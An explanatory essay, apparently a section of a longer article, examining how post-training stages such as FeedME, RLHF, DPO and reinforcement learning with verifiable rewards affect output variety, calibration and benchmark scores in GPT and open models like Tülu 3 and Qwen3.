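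## Can the differences be credited to the training stage?

Only some of the differences can be credited to the training stage. OpenAI usually changed the data along with the training method, and perhaps sometimes the model's size, so a difference between two released GPT models may have several causes. In 2022, many people blamed RLHF for the repetitive output of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. Experiments on open models, where researchers control each stage, confirm that RLHF can make answers less varied and that post-training tends to harm calibration. They also show that a stage's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the example answers and the reward, so a result from one series of models may not hold for another.

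### What else changed between the released models

The choice of base model for comparison can reverse the conclusion about a training stage's effect. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-002 solved fewer GSM8K problems than code-davinci-002. But it solved almost four times as many as davinci, so a comparison with davinci makes FeedME look highly beneficial.

Part of that gap between the base models may come from the program code in code-davinci-002's pre-training data. Training on code might teach a model to work in steps, but OpenAI released no pair of GPT models that differ only in that training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of code from that of other new data.

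OpenAI released davinci in June 2020, before researchers published GSM8K and MATH in 2021, so davinci's training data can't have included those problems, but a later model's might have. Using davinci-002, the base model that later replaced davinci, introduces another difference, because OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year after davinci's release.

Even two models with the same training method may have learned from different data. OpenAI warned of this in its index of models, explaining that it generally used the best datasets it had when it trained each model. Some of text-davinci-003's improvement over text-davinci-002 may therefore come from newer data rather than from PPO. OpenAI also never disclosed the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, so a smaller network could explain some of its lower scores.

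### The mistake about text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how little text-davinci-002's answers varied. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there is no one answer, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's answers to the same question varied widely.

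The models differed in the same way when asked for random numbers. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 0 to 100, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

The model also tended to return to the same ending. When Janus edited the middle of its answer about bugs and had it continue from there, it often still concluded that each person must decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. Sensible alternatives to the model's preferred words had such low probabilities that raising the temperature made nonsense words likely before it made those alternatives competitive.

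Janus mistakenly attributed the behaviour to RLHF, which seemed a natural explanation because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever answer scores highest. OpenAI also called these models InstructGPT, the name of the models in its RLHF paper. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens of people, none of whom pointed out the mistake, and published the post with "due to RLHF" in the title.

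Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI's model index listed the method as FeedME, a form of SFT. The observations about the model were still valid, but as evidence about SFT rather than RLHF.

FeedME can narrow a model's output without reinforcement learning because it keeps only answers with top marks. Suppose a model writes cautious answers half the time and bold ones half the time, and labelers give top marks to 30% of the cautious answers and 10% of the bold ones. Three-quarters of the selected answers will be cautious. If a model learns to match that mixture and OpenAI selects from its answers again, the cautious share rises to 90%. OpenAI published too little to show whether this selection caused the repetition or whether text-davinci-002 copied it from earlier models trained with RLHF.

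### What the follow-up found

Researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, tested text-davinci-003 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of option i. If all 101 numbers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the entropy is log 101, or about 4.6. If 97 has a probability of 50% and the other 100 are equally likely, the entropy falls to about 3.0.

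Text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not concentrate its answers on 97 when given janus's prompt. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models' answers. The researchers first used davinci as the base model, then added code-davinci-002 after a reader pointed out the error. They report that the addition changed little.

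They also checked a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which text-davinci-002's narrator kept leaving early. Davinci gave the story a similar turn in six of ten attempts, but these were run at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

The follow-up suggests that RLHF may preserve variety better than ordinary fine-tuning, because its penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. That is a weak explanation for text-davinci-003, because it started from text-davinci-002 and such a penalty would have helped to preserve text-davinci-002's preference for 97.

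A commenter objected that the entropy of a single token can miss repetition in whole texts. Janus's post describes a GPT model that OpenAI had trained too hard to write positive text, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. Each word of such a story might be hard to predict even though the ending never changes. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports measuring token-level and whole-text variety separately. In a controlled series of models, SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished texts.

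### The cleanest comparisons between GPT models

InstructGPT's SFT and PPO models share a base model, a size and a team of labelers, so comparing them is the best test of what reinforcement learning added. But the two models had slightly different starting points and learned from different prompts. Labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts, while customers supplied the prompts for PPO and for the test. PPO also benefited from the labelers' rankings, which the SFT model never used.

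The labelers' strong preference for the PPO model therefore reflects more, and more relevant, human data as well as a different algorithm. A fairer test would fine-tune the SFT model on the top-ranked answers to the same prompts. That would resemble FeedME, but no two released GPT models allow this comparison.

The comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training rules out differences in pre-training and size as explanations. But post-training included rule-based rewards as well as ordinary RLHF, and OpenAI did not publish results for the steps in between.

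### Stage-by-stage scores from open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its models after each training stage, along with the training data and code. In Ai2's *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Tülu 3 uses a version that adjusts for length:

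$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x, y_l is the other answer, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and β sets the scale. The loss is the same as the reward model's in the InstructGPT recipe, except that an answer's score is how much more probable it has become since SFT. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

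The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards, in that order. Some tests used somewhat different prompts for the 405-billion-parameter model, so comparisons are safest within a column.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
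| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 88.0 → 88.8 → 88.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |

In the two smaller models, DPO produced most of the improvement in mathematics. In the largest, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and training with verifiable rewards then raised it by 7.4. The same stage can therefore raise or lower a score, even with a published recipe and a single family of base models.

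Training with verifiable rewards made little difference except on the skills it rewarded, such as mathematics and following precise instructions. It changed the BIG-Bench Hard score by no more than 0.3 points at any model size. Chat tuning had a similarly uneven effect in the GPT-3.5 series.

Tülu 3's training data are very different from OpenAI's, although the stages have the same names. About 334,000 of its 939,000 SFT prompts (36%) are mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions for about 220,000 of those. InstructGPT's data had no such focus on mathematics. Tülu 3's preference data also included mathematics, which may be why DPO helped there.

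Lambert and colleagues used these tests to choose their data and settings, so some of the improvement reflects that selection. They held back other tests to check for this. The scores above also start with the SFT model, so they don't show how SFT changed the base model.

Formatting still affects scores in these newer comparisons. On the reading test DROP, Qwen 2.5's 72-billion-parameter model scored 34.2 and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.4, though the larger model is unlikely to be worse at reading comprehension. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores they report to models not following the format of the examples, or to other repetitive errors.

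Ai2's OLMo models extend this openness to pre-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that verifiable rewards improved results at both model sizes it compared. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 trained reasoning and instruction-following models through the same three kinds of stage, and also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can therefore study reinforcement learning with and without prior SFT, which the released GPT models don't allow.

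### Does RLHF reduce variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the suspicion about RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries, then with PPO and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

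Kirk and colleagues measured variety in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning between summaries (measured with another language model), and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's. The third showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike on some measures, which they consider the first rigorous evidence that RLHF itself can have this effect across different inputs.

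They also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which made the summaries of a given post even less varied and lowered their quality. If the penalty protected variety, as the Conjecture researchers suggested, the summaries should have become more varied.

Janus's suspicion about RLHF was therefore reasonable in general, even though it was wrong about text-davinci-002. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT rather than with the base model, so their results can't show how much variety FeedME had removed. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow instructions, and they suspect this is because their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible reason is that those SFT models had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which had already gone through RLHF.

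Although the RLHF models' answers were less varied, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred them to the SFT models' answers on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also compared how far each model's results fell on unfamiliar inputs. When models trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, the RLHF and SFT models' results fell by about the same amount. On instructions that required several steps in sequence, the RLHF model's results fell much less. RLHF may help most when users' requests differ greatly from the training data, although this evidence comes from one test with an automatic judge.

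### Does SFT memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a card game after training. The model has to make 24 from four cards, using each once. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, it can answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule.

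The second task was finding a route through a city. The models trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT so that it would answer in a usable format. They then continued training from that model either with more SFT or with PPO using automatically checked answers, with equal computation for each. The table gives results under the new rules. Card scores are the share of games solved, and route scores are the share of correct steps.

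| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Routes, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Routes, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT made the model worse at every task under the new rules. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, but the gains on the card game were only 3 to 3.5 points. The paper's title therefore suggests a stronger contrast than these results show.

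Reinforcement learning also depended on the SFT before it. Without SFT, the base model wrote long, disorganised answers that the checker couldn't use, and training failed. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule and reinforcement learning couldn't correct it. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from the chance to correct mistakes, since the checker identified what was wrong and let the model try again. In a separate comparison on the text card game, accuracy under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one.

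Later research suggests that better data can reduce SFT's tendency to memorise. Yu and colleagues cite work that varied the wording of prompts so that models would depend less on specific phrasing. They also cite studies in which models generalised poorly when their training examples lacked written reasoning. Other methods replace an expert's answers with the model's own correct ones, or add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Chu and colleagues tested one way of doing SFT, and these alternatives might have held up better under the new rules.

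### Does mathematics training carry over to other tasks?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct, fully reasoned solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

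| Tests | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests, but its four scores there average 51.0.)

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but SFT more than halved the average score on tasks that need little reasoning. Some of that drop probably came from unusable answers. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up content, the SFT model scored 2.3% and the base model 35.7%. Guessing yes or no should be right about half the time, so both models must often have failed to give a readable answer.

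The researchers also surveyed more than 20 existing reasoning models. To measure how well mathematics training carried over, they divided the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher values on this measure than models trained with SFT. But the measure can mislead, so the average scores are a better guide. In the controlled experiment, a second SFT model, trained on solutions without extended reasoning, got a value of 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning. Its value was so high because it had improved little at mathematics, which made the denominator small, and because its score on a planning test had risen from 10.7 to 69.3.

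To find out why SFT did more damage, Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved each model from the base model. They reduced the networks' internal activity to two dimensions and calculated how far its average position shifted during training. On mathematics, the distance was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after SFT on reasoned solutions. Reinforcement learning also changed next-token probabilities less than SFT did, and the words it affected most in mathematics were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

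The internal distances don't fully explain the losses. On tasks that need little reasoning, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for SFT, but reinforcement learning scored 53.2 on average and SFT scored 21.1. The SFT model also learned to imitate another model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model trained on its own solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the losses came from imitation itself or from unfamiliar writing.

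### What gpt-oss allows

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Researchers can therefore read the models' answer probabilities, study their internal activity and sample as many answers as their computing resources allow. They can also train the models further and measure the effect of the added training stage.

Outside researchers can't measure how OpenAI's post-training changed gpt-oss, because OpenAI released no base version. A high calibration error in gpt-oss, for example, could have arisen in pre-training or at any later stage. Training gpt-oss further on ordinary text might make it behave more like a base model, but it would produce a new model rather than restore the original one.

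### Which GPT findings hold up

The controlled work supports the finding that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this in all six pairs of open models they compared on MMLU. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a related problem in forecasting. They gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics that later declined. On the longest forecasts, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model had at least ten times the error of its base version for 41% of the epidemics. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the share was 63%. No series showed a gap that large when growth was steady and didn't reverse. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

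Experiments on open models also support two other GPT findings. They show that PPO can make output less varied, which is consistent with the small gains from repeated sampling in tuned GPT models. They also show that fine-tuning can lower scores on tasks unlike its training examples, which is consistent with the losses after FeedME.

SFT doesn't generally harm mathematical reasoning. FeedME lowered code-davinci-002's mathematics scores, but SFT on worked solutions greatly raised Qwen3-14B's, as it had DeepSeek's. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily harm reading either. PPO lowered InstructGPT's reading scores when OpenAI left out the pre-training text, but in Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left the DROP score almost unchanged (62.5 to 62.6 for the smallest model and 74.1 to 74.3 for the middle one). This difference may be because InstructGPT's reward measured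 approval, while Tülu 3's measured correctness.

Other GPT findings depend on data that OpenAI has never published. Open experiments cannot show why gpt-3.5-turbo called so many stories unclear, because the cause may be its labelers' instructions or its chat examples. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of text-davinci-003's stronger certainty effect came from PPO itself and how much from preferences specific to OpenAI's labelers. To settle these questions, OpenAI would have to repeat one training stage with everything else fixed, or release the models and data others need to do so.
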